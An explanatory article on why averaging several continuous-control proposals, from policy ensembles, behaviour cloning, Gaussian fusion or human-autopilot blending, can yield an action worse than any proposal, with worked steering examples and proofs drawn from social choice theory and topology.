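# Compromise actions: when averaging continuous-control policies produces a worse action than any of them proposed

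## Policies, ensembles and actions with several good answers

A compromise action is an average of several proposed actions that is worse than any of them. In the usual illustration, a car is heading for an obstacle. One controller proposes a swerve to the left, another proposes an equal swerve to the right, and the average sends the car straight into the obstacle. The problem arises in continuous control, the part of robotics and machine learning in which a machine acts by setting real numbers, such as a steering angle, motor torque or gripper position. Designers often have several proposed values for one of these numbers, but the machine can use only one at a time.

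Averaging is the obvious way to combine several proposed actions, and it often helps. Januszewski, Olko and colleagues (2021) found in *Continuous Control With Ensemble Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients* that averaging several controllers trained on the same data improved performance on simulated control tasks. Problems arise when the proposals correspond to different good actions rather than being noisy versions of the same one.

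### The basic terms

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a robot, say, or a program that plays a game) learns by trial and error which behaviour earns reward. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an online introduction to the field, defines a policy, also called an actor, as the rule the agent uses to decide what to do. A driving policy, for example, might take in a camera image and return a steering angle. A deterministic policy always returns the same action for the same observation. A stochastic policy returns a probability distribution from which the agent draws its action. A common kind is the Gaussian policy, which computes a central action μ and adds noise of size σ, so that a = μ + σz, with z a random draw from a normal distribution. Its draws scatter around a single centre, so it cannot represent two good actions that lie far apart.

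A continuous action consists of one or more real numbers. *Ensembles for Continuous Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (Duell and Udluft, 2013) uses a simulated gas turbine in which each action is a pair of numbers, the changes to two control settings. Chess has discrete actions, since the list of legal moves is finite and a player can't execute an average of castling and taking a bishop. Duell and Udluft point out that several policies can easily agree on one item from a short list, but usually only one policy will propose a given real-valued action.

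The value function Q(s, a) is the total future reward that an agent can expect if it starts in state s, takes action a, and then follows a fixed policy, which in the optimal version is the best possible policy. For the car, Q is high for a steering angle that leads past the obstacle and low for one that ends in a crash. Several actions can share the highest value, as OpenAI notes, and then all of them are optimal. A real controller has to learn an estimate of Q, and the estimate may be wrong.

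An ensemble is a group of policies that control one machine together. Duell and Udluft's ensembles had 25 members. A member's proposal is the action it outputs at a given moment, such as "steer to −0.60". If a single policy makes several predictions for the same moment, these are also proposals. An aggregation rule is a function that turns the proposals a₁, …, aₙ into the one action that the machine executes. Examples include taking the mean and always executing the first member's proposal.

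A mode is a cluster of similar actions that come up often, separated from other clusters by actions that rarely come up. Swerves to the left of an obstacle form one mode and swerves to the right another. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally for the actions of human or programmed experts. For each observation s, the expert's actions lie in finitely many sets C₁(s), …, C_K(s), and the smallest distance between any two of these sets, written Δ(s), is greater than zero. The behaviour is unimodal if K = 1 and multimodal if K ≥ 2. The actions in a mode are not necessarily good, since ten badly trained policies can all propose similar actions that lead to a crash.

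### Where several proposals come from

The most direct way to get an ensemble is to train a policy more than once. Duell and Udluft ran their training procedure 25 times, each time for 2,500 passes over the data. The quality of the resulting policies kept fluctuating, so longer training did not remove the risk of ending with a poor one. Testing each candidate on a real turbine could reduce output or damage hardware, so they pooled the candidates rather than rely on any single one.

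Repeated training takes a lot of computation, and engineers have found other ways to build an ensemble. In *SEERL*, Saphal, Ravindran and colleagues (2021) list several, including running one algorithm with different settings, using different algorithms, and training several networks in parallel. Their own method gets all the members from one training run. The learning steps shrink until the policy settles, the program saves a copy, and the step size then jumps back up to push the policy away from where it settled. In one of their schedules, this happens five times in a million steps. A selection procedure then keeps a subset of policies that perform well and differ from one another, though the experiments showed that extremely diverse policies make a poor ensemble. At run time, the program collects one action from each selected policy and combines them.

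Sampling a single stochastic policy repeatedly can also produce any number of proposals. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a robot policy that starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a sequence of actions is left. The starting noise helps determine which of several good actions the process ends at, and further noise along the way can still move it from one to another. The robot model π0 uses a related method that turns noise into actions in ten steps, and according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), different noise samples can lead to distinct strategies. Samples from such policies can therefore fall into separate modes, unlike samples from a Gaussian policy.

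A less obvious kind of ensemble comes from querying one policy at different times. Many robot policies predict an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions. Executing a whole chunk before querying the policy again would delay the response to new observations and might cause a jolt where one chunk ends and the next begins, so the robot in *NestDex* (2026) queries its policy at every time step. The chunks then overlap, and several of them contain a prediction for the same moment. In the setup in *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026), each chunk has 16 entries, of which 15 are still usable when it arrives, and a new chunk arrives every two steps. Any given moment therefore falls inside seven or eight chunks, except near the start and end of a run. Averaging these predictions is called temporal ensembling, and *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic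 Control?* (2026) describes policies that predict chunks as implicit ensembles. Some members of such an ensemble use more recent observations than others.

Proposals don't all have to come from learned policies. When a driver and an autopilot share control of a car, they may choose different steering angles, but the front wheels can only take one. A robot may also run separate behaviours at once, one steering towards the goal and another away from walls, each proposing its own values for the same wheel speeds.

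These sources differ in why the proposals disagree. Policies trained on the same reward disagree because training is imperfect, whereas a driver and an autopilot may have different goals. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) makes this distinction for whole policies. It studies agents whose reward functions differ, and contrasts this with earlier work that treated each agent's reward as a noisy version of one true reward. The distinction affects what counts as success, because with one true reward the combined action can be checked against a single Q, but with several rewards an action can be good for one party and bad for another.

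### Why good actions form separate clusters

Obstacles are the plainest cause of separate clusters of good actions, because they rule out the middle of the range and leave good actions on either side. In *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute the clusters for a walking robot directly from the geometry. The robot's action is a forward distance and a heading. For each nearby obstacle, the program draws a line through the obstacle's closest point, at right angles to the direction from the robot. It then finds where these lines cross one another and the edges of a 3-metre square around the robot. Crossings that lie on the robot's side of every line mark possible ways through, either between two obstacles or past one of them on the left or the right. If the way to the goal is clear, the program adds the goal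 direction as another candidate. The number of candidates varies with the layout, so no fixed number of modes would suit all observations.

The same thing happens in a tabletop experiment in *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), where a robot has to push a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle in between. Of the 100 demonstrations collected, half pass the obstacle on the left and half on the right.

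Clusters can form without any obstacle when a task has more than one solution. Chi and colleagues use a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go round it from either side. *Physical AI* gives the example of a cup, which a robot can grasp by the handle or the rim. In one test task in *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), the action is a point in an image, and any point on a valid object is correct, so an image with several valid objects has several disconnected regions of correct answers. Datres and colleagues point to inverse kinematics, the problem of finding joint angles that put a robot's hand in a given place. An arm can often reach the same spot with its elbow up or down, and there may be no valid path of solutions between the two sets of joint angles.

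Another cause is the people or programs that a policy learns from. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce recorded expert actions, so the policy inherits any variety in the recordings. Datres and colleagues attribute this variety to differing expert styles, equally good choices, and factors that influenced the expert but are missing from the observation. One driver may have a habit of overtaking early, for example. Habit also affects the order in which people do tasks. In a simulated kitchen that Chi and colleagues use, each human demonstration completes four tasks, in no fixed order. Peng and colleagues' data illustrate the missing factors. The planner that generated their demonstrations had access to the whole map, while the robot senses only its immediate surroundings. The planner might go left because of a dead end far off to the right, a choice that seems arbitrary given what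 the robot can observe.

However, separate plans do not always produce separate actions. Peng and colleagues found that the demonstrated actions could fall into distinct groups near the start of a route, but that later on, routes with different futures could have overlapping current actions. Two plans may agree on the next quarter of a second and then diverge, so the actions proposed for a single moment can look unimodal even when the plans behind them are not.

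### A steering problem with two good answers

A small example makes the terms concrete. A car must choose one steering value a, from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and an obstacle blocks every a with an absolute value below 0.3. The state stays fixed, so Q depends on a alone:

Q(a) = 1 − (|a| − 0.6)² if |a| ≥ 0.3

Q(a) = −10 if |a| < 0.3

The best actions are −0.6 and +0.6, both with Q = 1. Q varies little among the angles that avoid the obstacle. It is still 0.84 at full lock in either direction and 0.91 when passing exactly at the obstacle's edge. At a slightly smaller angle, Q drops to −10, which represents a collision. With the two free intervals as the sets, K = 2 and Δ = 0.6 in the notation of Datres and colleagues.

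Two groups of policies face this problem. The small group has two members, one for each side. The larger group has five:

| Group | Proposal | Side | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −0.60 | left | 1 |
| Small | +0.60 | right | 1 |
| Larger | −0.65 | left | 0.9975 |
| Larger | −0.60 | left | 1 |
| Larger | −0.55 | left | 0.9975 |
| Larger | +0.60 | right | 1 |
| Larger | +0.62 | right | 0.9996 |

All seven proposals are nearly perfect, and the best and worst in the larger group differ by only 0.0025. The larger group has two modes. The left mode has three proposals spread over 0.10, and the right mode has two within 0.02 of each other. The closest proposals from opposite modes are 1.15 apart, and the blocked range lies between them. No member has made an error that the others need to correct, so any serious loss must come from how the proposals are combined.

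The example is simplified. It covers one moment, although a real car's controller selects an action many times a second and can switch to a different one each time. It also assumes that Q is known exactly, while a real controller would have an estimate at best.

### Combining actions as social choice

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences, votes or judgements into one decision. It goes back to Condorcet and Borda in eighteenth-century France, and the economist Kenneth Arrow's work made it a modern field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines an aggregation rule as a function that assigns a group decision to each admissible combination of individual votes. A robot whose policies disagree needs such a function, with proposals in place of votes. *Unifying Ensemble Methods for Q-learning via Social Choice Theory* (Chourasia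 and Singla, 2019) applies the theory to ensembles that choose from a finite list of actions. It treats the members as voters, the actions as candidates, and each member's Q-values as its ballot, and shows that several existing ensemble methods are familiar voting rules. The analogy is harder to apply to continuous actions, because there are infinitely many candidates and a rule can't count how many a voter ranks below a given one. Alamdari and colleagues had the same difficulty with whole policies, and instead measured the volume of the options that the agent likes less. Social choice theory also provides precise questions to ask of any rule, such as whether the result depends on who made which proposal, and whether a group that agrees on an action always gets it.

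## Why the average of two good actions can be bad

In the steering example, the car hits the obstacle if it executes the average of either group's proposals. The small group proposes −0.60 and +0.60, which average to 0, the centre of the blocked range. The larger group's five proposals add up to −0.58, so their mean is −0.116, which is also inside the blocked range. Q is −10 for both averages, although every proposed action has a value of at least 0.9975.

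Unequal weights let the car clear the obstacle only if one side has at least three quarters of the weight, because giving the left proposal weight w and the right one 1 − w produces the action 0.6 − 1.2w. Even then, averaging lowers Q. With four members at −0.60 and one at +0.60, the mean is −0.36, which clears the obstacle with Q = 0.94, less than any of the five would have achieved alone.

Averaging proposals from the same side works well. The larger group's three left proposals average to −0.60, the best action on that side. The two right proposals average to 0.61, which has Q = 0.9999, compared with a mean Q of 0.9998 for the two individually.

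### When the average is safe

The difference lies in the shape of Q between the proposals. A function is concave on an interval if a straight line between any two points of its graph never rises above the graph, as near the top of a smooth hill. If Q is concave over the range that the proposals span, Jensen's inequality, a standard result about such functions, gives

Q(ā) ≥ [Q(a₁) + … + Q(aₙ)] / n,

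where ā is the mean of the proposals. The average is then at least as good as the members are on average, though it can still lose to the best member. If Q(a) = 1 − (a − 0.6)², for example, the proposals 0.2 and 0.6 are worth 0.84 and 1. Their average, 0.4, is worth 0.96, which is above the members' mean of 0.92 but below the better proposal.

Concavity therefore rules out compromise actions, since an action whose value is at least the members' mean can't be worse than every member. For a single real-valued action, a weaker condition is enough. If Q rises to one peak and then falls, any point between two proposals is at least as good as the worse of them, so a compromise action can occur only if Q dips somewhere between the proposals.

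Curvature gives the approximate size of the gain or loss. Write two proposals as c − d and c + d, so that c is their average and d is half the distance between them. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point from its slope and curvature there, gives

Q(c ± d) ≈ Q(c) ± Q′(c)d + ½Q″(c)d².

The slope terms cancel in the mean of the two values, which leaves

Q(c) − ½[Q(c − d) + Q(c + d)] ≈ −½Q″(c)d².

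Averaging raises the value if Q curves downwards at the midpoint, where Q″(c) is negative, and lowers it if Q curves upwards, as at the bottom of a dip. For the left proposals −0.65 and −0.55, d is 0.05 and Q″ is −2, so the gain is 0.0025, exactly the increase from 0.9975 to 1. With more than two proposals, their variance replaces d². When the action consists of several numbers, the effect depends on the curvature along the line between the proposals, so averaging can help in one direction and hurt in another.

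The formula is reliable only when the proposals are close together and Q is smooth. In the steering example, the proposals are −0.6 and +0.6, and Q is flat at −10 around their midpoint. Q″(0) is therefore 0, so the formula gives a loss of 0, but the true loss is 11.

Concavity can sometimes be proved. In *Deep Hedging Under Non-Convexity*, Maggiolo, Nuti and colleagues (2025) studied an investor who has sold an option, a contract that may require a payment later, and who adjusts a holding of shares at each trading date to offset the risk. They proved that the optimal Q is concave in the size of the holding if the investor's utility is increasing and concave in wealth, and if each extra share traded costs at least as much as the one before. The proof works backwards from the last date. Final utility is concave in wealth, and averaging over possible market moves and choosing the best next trade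 both preserve concavity. In such a market, advisers could average their recommended holdings without risking a compromise action.

Few control problems come with a proof that Q is concave in the action, and forcing the learned estimate of Q to be concave doesn't help if the true Q has two peaks. *Greedy Actor-Critic* (2018) tested methods that use concave estimates in an environment with two high-value regions, only one of which contained the best action. Raising the estimate around one region necessarily lowered it around the other, and these methods struggled to find the best action.

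### Why averaging usually helps

The usual case for averaging assumes one correct value y, with each proposal judged by its squared error. Then

(ā − y)² = mean of (aᵢ − y)² − mean of (aᵢ − ā)².

The squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus their spread. The spread is never negative, so the average is at least as accurate as the members are on average, and more accurate whenever they disagree. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) credits this identity to a 1995 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby. The proof in *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) writes each member's error as y − aᵢ = (y − ā) − (aᵢ − ā), where y is the target, aᵢ is the member's output and ā is the average, then squares it. The cross terms add up to zero because the deviations aᵢ − ā do.

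Suppose the only correct steering value is 0.60 and two policies propose 0.50 and 0.80. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.025, and the variance of the two proposals is 0.0225. The average proposal, 0.65, has a squared error of 0.0025, a tenth of the policies' mean squared error. Most of the error cancelled because one policy steered too little and the other too much.

The identity is the exact version of the curvature formula. If Q(a) = −(a − y)², then −½Q″ is 1, and the gain from averaging equals the spread. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends the result to many other measures of error. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) uses it for AI forecasters that answer yes-or-no questions. They all predict the same outcome, so the more they disagree, the more averaging helps.

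With two good actions, there is no single y. Each member of the small steering group has zero error relative to the best action on its own side, and the spread is 0.36, so the identity would give the average a squared error of −0.36, which is impossible. Treating +0.6 as the only target would make the identity hold again, but the left swerve would then count as a large mistake, and the average would seem to be an improvement, with a squared error of 0.36 against a mean of 0.72 for the members. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* points out that the spread doesn't depend on y. A designer who sees only how much the proposals differ therefore can't tell whether they are errors that will cancel or good actions that should be treated as separate targets.

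### Obstacles, dips and bad coordinates

The average of two allowed actions can itself be disallowed if the set of allowed actions is not convex. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its members, so averages of its members stay inside it. An obstacle leaves a gap in the set of safe actions, and the average of two safe actions can fall in that gap. Gaps can also arise without a physical obstacle. Maggiolo and colleagues point out that limits on an investor's cash can split the permitted holdings into separate ranges.

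Q can also dip between two good actions even when every action is allowed. In another test, trading costs 0.25 per share, capped at 0.05, so the investor pays nothing more after the first fifth of a share. A small trade avoids most of the fee, and a large one gets the most protection for the full fee. A trade in between can incur the full fee but provide only part of the protection, so Q has two peaks.

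The steering problem has a similar version in which a patch of rough road replaces the obstacle:

Q(a) = 1 − (a² − 0.36)²

The peaks are still at ±0.6 with Q = 1, but Q at the centre is now 0.87. Averaging the small group's proposals therefore lowers Q by 0.13, compared with 11 before. The curvature formula predicts a loss of 0.26, twice the true figure, because the proposals are so far apart. For proposals at −0.1 and +0.1, it predicts a loss of 0.0072, close to the true loss of 0.0071.

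In robotics, an action's value (Q) can change abruptly or gradually as the action varies. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (Jain, Kosaka and colleagues, 2024) reports that Q has several local peaks or discontinuities in tasks such as handling objects with a robot hand.

Bad coordinates can produce a bad average even when Q has a single peak. Headings of 179° and −179° are only 2° apart, but their numerical average is 0°, the opposite direction, because the numbering jumps from 180° to −180°. The headings that lie between them, around 180°, may be good. Adding the two headings as unit vectors gives the right direction here, although no method of averaging rotations works for every set of directions.

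Orientations in three dimensions raise the same difficulty. Robots often store them as quaternions, lists of four numbers in which q and −q represent the same orientation. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) ensure that two quaternions have a positive dot product before blending them, which prevents a jump between the two representations. Better coordinates can remove errors that come only from how orientations are written as numbers, but the average of two actions that avoid an obstacle can still hit it.

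### Learning the midpoint from two demonstrators

A single network can output a compromise action without any ensemble at run time, because the averaging can happen during training. Suppose one demonstrator always steers to −0.6 and another always steers to +0.6, in situations that look identical to the network. A common way to train the network is to minimise its mean squared distance from the demonstrations. If its output is a, that distance is

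½(a + 0.6)² + ½(a − 0.6)² = a² + 0.36,

which is smallest at a = 0. This is the error-minus-spread identity rearranged, with demonstrations in place of proposals. The mean squared distance from a set of points equals the squared distance from their mean plus their spread, so the mean always minimises it. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture density networks*, had already warned that the average of several correct target values may not be correct, and proposed networks that output a whole probability distribution.

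On four synthetic tasks with several valid routes, Datres and colleagues found that a deterministic policy predicted a path between the routes and never succeeded. *ZipDrift* (2026) isolates the cause more precisely, in a simulated task where a network supplies a one-number correction to a short-range planner. Predicting the mean, which squared-error training converges to when the labels mix both modes, led to a crash in 42.9% of the situations with two modes. A similar network trained on labels that always came from the better mode had a crash rate of 0.8%. The harm came from having different labels for the same situation. The better-mode labels also switched sides as the situation changed, but they did so consistently, so the network could learn the switch.

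Evidence from more realistic tasks is harder to interpret. Peng and colleagues trained two single-action policies on their navigation demonstrations, and the policies collided in 56–85% of trials. The policies moved smoothly, as one would expect from averaging. However, two policies that can represent several actions also collided in at least 80% of trials on unfamiliar maps, so averaging can't be the only reason these tasks are hard. Peng and colleagues say they have not established the cause of each collision.

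Squared-error training doesn't always produce the midpoint either. According to *Diffusion-2BC*, the network may collapse to one dominant mode. *MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a navigation task with four routes. Its deterministic policy, which builds each new action from the robot's recent movements, tended to follow a single route, and the paper attributes its occasional collisions to averaging. The paper also notes that the demonstrations diverge only in some phases of a task. There may be several good directions at a junction, but there is only one in a narrow gap, where averaging is harmless.

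### Multiplying two confident beliefs

Some systems combine probability distributions over actions instead of the actions themselves. This seems safer, since a distribution carries information about uncertainty, but with Gaussians it leads back to an average. If two controllers have Gaussian beliefs about the best action, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², the product of their densities, rescaled to total one, is another Gaussian with

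μ = (μ₁σ₂² + μ₂σ₁²) / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

σ² = σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²).

The combined mean is an average weighted toward the more certain controller. The combined variance is smaller than either controller's own, and it doesn't depend on how far apart the two means are.

If two beliefs are centred on −0.6 and +0.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, their product is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.07. The blocked range then extends more than four standard deviations to each side, so nearly every draw leads to a crash. An action near 0 is extremely unlikely under either belief. Before rescaling, the product's peak is about e⁻³⁶ times as high as it would be if the two beliefs had the same centre, but rescaling removes this sign of conflict. *PrefPoE* (2025), which multiplies two Gaussian policies to guide exploration during training, presents the sharper result as a way to emphasise actions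 on which both agree, but two distant Gaussians give a sharp result even when there are no such actions.

Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, used these formulas to combine a learned policy with a hand-written controller. On two routes through a cluttered office, the learned policy alone collided both times. The hand-written controller finished in 274 and 277 seconds, and the combination finished in 135 and 117 seconds. They still list the case of two confident, opposed controllers as a limitation, because averaging them could produce unsafe behaviour.

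Their design partly protects against disagreement within the learned policy, which is an ensemble. It replaces the ensemble's predictions with one Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. If the members split evenly between −0.6 and +0.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean is 0 but the variance is 0.37. Multiplying this Gaussian by a controller's distribution with mean +0.6 and variance 0.01 gives a mean of 0.58, and the car passes safely, because the policy's high variance gives it little weight. This doesn't help when the policy and the controller both have low variance.

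Reducing a mixture to a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance is dangerous when nothing else corrects the result. In *Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Model for Robotic Policy Imitation*, Pignat and Calinon (2019) fitted a model to demonstrations that pass an obstacle above or below. Sampling from the full model reproduced both routes, but when they reduced it to a single Gaussian, the average command went straight ahead and failed. They still used the reduction in their real-arm experiments because it is fast and those tasks had only one mode. A product of distributions with several peaks can keep those peaks, but it takes more computation.

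### When a safe driver and a safe autopilot collide

In shared control, a person and an automatic system steer the same machine, such as a wheelchair or a car. The standard method, linear blending, executes

u = K_h u_h + K_R u_R, with K_h + K_R = 1,

where u_h is the human's command and u_R is the autopilot's. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, argued that this can turn two safe paths into an unsafe one, and derived the assumptions under which blending makes sense.

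He starts from a probability distribution over what the human, the robot and the people around them will do. It has three factors. The first predicts the human's path h from the inputs so far, and the second gives more weight to robot paths f that are safe and efficient. The third, exp(−(h − f)²/2γ), measures agreement between the two paths. It shrinks as the robot departs from the human's path, and γ sets how much departure is tolerable. The robot executes its own part of the most probable combination.

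Trautman's first theorem recovers linear blending from this model by making two simplifications. It treats the human's current input as their whole intention, with no uncertainty, and it replaces the distribution over robot paths with a single Gaussian of variance σ² around one peak. The model then becomes a product of two Gaussians, one centred on the human's command with variance γ and the other on the autopilot's with variance σ². Its most probable action is the linear blend with K_h = σ²/(σ² + γ), so blending is correct when the human and the autopilot each have one plan.

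A later theorem covers predictions with several peaks, where either party has more than one plausible plan. The blend is then generally no longer the most probable combination, and Trautman concludes that it is suboptimal for agreement, safety and efficiency jointly. He accepts that blending remains optimal if the two chosen paths are close.

In the steering example, suppose the driver steers to +0.5, while the autopilot slightly prefers −0.6 (weight 0.55) to +0.6 (weight 0.45). Averaging the driver's command equally with the autopilot's preferred option gives −0.05, which causes a collision. Trautman's method multiplies each option's weight by exp(−D²/(2(γ + σ²))), where D is its distance from the driver's command. With γ = 0.09 and σ² = 0.01, the left option's weight falls to about 0.001 and the right option's to 0.43. The robot therefore steers right, to +0.59, a compromise between the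 driver's command and the autopilot's option within the same mode.

The theorem uses Trautman's own model as the standard for judging blending. His method needs a good estimate of a distribution that nobody knows in advance, and he ran no experiments. In a sequel, *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016), Trautman used thought experiments to argue against the obvious fix, a safeguard that ignores dangerous human commands. In one, a crowd is waiting for a lift. The operator hears the lift about to arrive and directs the robot through the space that will soon open up. The safeguard detects only people in the way and overrides the operator, so the robot ends up stuck at the edge of the moving crowd.

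Guler and colleagues keep the blend and add a different safeguard after it. Their system gives the autopilot less weight when its target is far from the human's, then passes the blended target to a program that computes the arm's joint angles. The program limits how fast the arm can approach a safety margin around each obstacle, and the limit gets stricter as the arm gets closer to the margin. Unlike a simple override, this can alter the command slightly and leave the rest of the human's intention intact.

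They tested it with ten people who moved three cubes through a cluttered virtual scene. Without the filter, blending tended to cause more collisions than leaving the human in sole control. The filter reduced collisions when control was blended, but the fewest occurred with the filter and no blending. Because there were so few participants, they do not claim that the differences in collisions are statistically significant. The filter also made joint movement jerkier, and brief violations remained in simulation because the filter works in discrete steps with local approximations.

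Even a perfect filter of this kind corrects only forbidden actions. Moving the larger steering group's average to the nearest permitted value would change the action from −0.116 to −0.3 and raise Q from −10 to 0.91. That would prevent the crash, but every member of the group had proposed a better action. On the rough road, where nothing is forbidden, the filter would leave the bad average unchanged.

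### How separate training runs bring the problem back

A single deterministic actor that learns from Q usually avoids the midpoint. Training shifts its action in the direction that increases Q, so on the rough road an actor that starts at −0.2 moves left until it reaches −0.6. A policy with random noise can also settle on one peak. *PFPN* (2020) trained a Gaussian policy on a reward with peaks at −0.25 and 0.75, and the policy covered only one of them.

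An actor may settle on the worse peak. Maggiolo and colleagues trained a standard gradient-based hedging system 100 times on the capped-fee problem, and it found the right peak in about 26% of runs, which matched the chance that the network's random starting values already favoured that peak. In *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017), a deterministic method learned to move a simulated body forwards in 80% of runs and backwards, the worse option, in the other 20%.

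Maggiolo and colleagues also proved that when the action is a single number, any continuous path from a policy at one peak to a policy at the other must pass through the dip between them, where the value is lower. This makes it hard for an actor to switch peaks during training. An average of actors from both sides can land in that same dip.

Training more actors makes a split more likely. If each run independently has an 80% chance of learning one mode and a 20% chance of learning the other, two actors disagree 32% of the time, and a group of five contains both modes 67% of the time. When a split occurs, whether the average is bad depends on the weights and on the width of the dip.

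## What every way of combining actions must give up

Like the mean, any deterministic rule steers the small group into the obstacle if it ignores which policy made each proposal and treats left and right alike.

### Why symmetry leads to the middle

A rule executes the action F(x, y) when the first member proposes x and the second proposes y. The rule is deterministic if the same proposals always lead to the same action. It is anonymous if exchanging the members doesn't change the action, so that F(x, y) = F(y, x). It has mirror symmetry if swapping left and right in both proposals also swaps them in the action, so that F(−x, −y) = −F(x, y).

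Now let the proposals be −a and +a. Mirror symmetry gives

F(a, −a) = −F(−a, a),

and anonymity gives

F(a, −a) = F(−a, a).

F(−a, a) therefore equals its own negative, and the only such number is 0. With a = 0.6, the car crashes.

The proof doesn't depend on how the rule computes its answer, so it holds even for a trained neural network that has these symmetries. It also extends to larger groups whose proposals are symmetric around 0, such as −0.65, −0.55, 0.55 and 0.65. To avoid returning 0, a rule has to choose at random, give some member a special role, or favour one side.

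A rule that also takes the scene into account can sometimes choose a side without violating mirror symmetry, which then only requires that reflecting the scene and the proposals together reflects the result. For example, the rule can choose to go right because there is a second obstacle on the left. If the scene is its own mirror image, however, the proof still applies. Consulting Q doesn't help in the steering example, because −0.6 and +0.6 have exactly the same value. A learned estimate of Q would almost never be equal for both, so its small errors would determine which side is chosen.

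### Two voters and two options

Voting theory has the same conflict. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) gives a short proof that with two voters and two options, no rule can treat the voters alike, treat the options alike and always produce a single winner. Suppose one voter prefers left, the other prefers right, and left wins. If both voters switch their preferences, right must win because the rule treats the options alike. But the new ballots are the old ones with the voters exchanged, so left must still win because the rule treats the voters alike, which is a contradiction.

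The steering rule avoids the contradiction because it has a third action, 0, which reflection leaves unchanged. Adding a third option, "straight on", to the vote has the same effect. Suppose both voters rank it last. Swapping left and right still gives the same ballots with the voters swapped, so the winner must be an option that swapping left and right doesn't change. The only such option is "straight on", so a rule that treats all voters equally and all options equally must elect the option both voters like least.

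Xia describes two ways to break ties in elections, one that follows a fixed ranking of the options and another that follows a designated voter. For the car, the first would be "if tied, go left", which gives up mirror symmetry, and the second would be "if tied, follow member 1", which gives up anonymity. Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, proves a general version for rankings of any kind. If some symmetry of the data exchanges two tied candidates, a rule that ignores their names can't rank one above the other. Breaking the tie requires something from outside the data, such as a coin flip or alphabetical order. A sports league can leave the tie and declare joint winners, but a car has to break it because it needs a single steering angle.

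### What an odd number of members changes

A group with an odd number of policies can't split evenly between −a and +a, so its median proposal is on the side that the majority chose. In the larger steering group, the median is −0.55, which avoids the obstacle.

Odd groups can still have symmetric proposals. The members then pair off as mirror images, and the one left over must be its own mirror image, so it proposed 0. Symmetry therefore forces an odd group's car straight ahead only if some member proposed that. But if the proposals are −0.6, 0 and +0.6, the single faulty member that proposed 0 causes a crash under any deterministic rule with both symmetries.

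With more than two options, an odd number of voters no longer guarantees that a rule can have all three voting properties. Xia cites a theorem by Hervé Moulin that such a rule is impossible if and only if the number of options can be written as a sum of divisors of the number of voters, each greater than 1. With two options, it is impossible only when the number of voters is even. With three options, it is impossible for three voters. Feys uses the classic example, in which the voters' rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB. Replacing A with B, B with C and C with A leaves the same three ballots, so nothing distinguishes the options.

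In the control version, three members propose positions at the corners of an equilateral triangle with a round obstacle in the middle. Rotating the triangle by 120° about its centre leaves the set of proposed positions unchanged. A deterministic, anonymous rule that respects rotations must therefore choose the centre, which is inside the obstacle and which no member proposed.

### No continuous rule on a circle

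Some action spaces cause a conflict even if the designer is willing to favour one side. A rule is continuous if small enough changes in the proposals change the executed action as little as desired. It is unanimous if it executes any action that all members propose. In *Social choice and the topology of spaces of preferences*, Chichilnisky (1980) traced part of the difficulty of social choice to topology, the study of features, such as holes, that survive stretching and bending. She proved that no rule on a circle or sphere is continuous, anonymous and unanimous. According to *Topological Aggregation, the Twin Paradox and the No Show Paradox* (Chèze, 2018), Beno Eckmann had proved this independently in 1954.

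In Chichilnisky's setting, points on the circle represent people's preferences. Crespo and Sánchez-Gabites (2017), in *Solving the Social Choice Problem Under Equality Constraints*, use a version closer to control, in which each member names a point in a set X and the rule must return a point in X. If X is the set of allowed actions, the rule can never return a forbidden one.

Lauwers (1999), in *Topological Social Choice*, proves the theorem by counting turns. For two members who propose headings, the argument goes as follows:

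1. Keep the second member's heading fixed and turn the first member's slowly through a full circle. The proposals end where they began, so the result does too. It moved continuously, so it has made a whole number of turns, d, which may be zero or negative.
2. By anonymity, the result also makes d turns if the second member turns and the first stays still.
3. Now turn both headings together. This motion can change gradually into turning first one and then the other, and a whole number of turns can't change gradually. The result therefore makes 2d turns.
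4. But the members agree throughout the joint turn, so unanimity makes the result follow them for exactly one turn. Hence 2d = 1, which is impossible for a whole number.

With n members, the equation becomes nd = 1, which has no whole-number solution for any n above 1.

Suppose a rule combines two headings by bisecting the angle between them. If both headings start at 0° and one turns through a full circle, the bisector turns half as fast and reaches 180°. But both headings are then back at 0°, where unanimity requires the rule to return 0°, so the rule must jump somewhere during the turn.

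Lauwers gives three rules that each satisfy all but one of the requirements. Always choosing the same heading is continuous and anonymous, but not unanimous. Averaging angles measured from 0° to 360° is anonymous and unanimous, but not continuous, because the result jumps where 360° wraps back to 0°. The third rule, for two members, blends their headings with weights that depend on how far apart they are. It follows the second member when they nearly agree and the first when they are opposed, so it is continuous and unanimous, but not anonymous.

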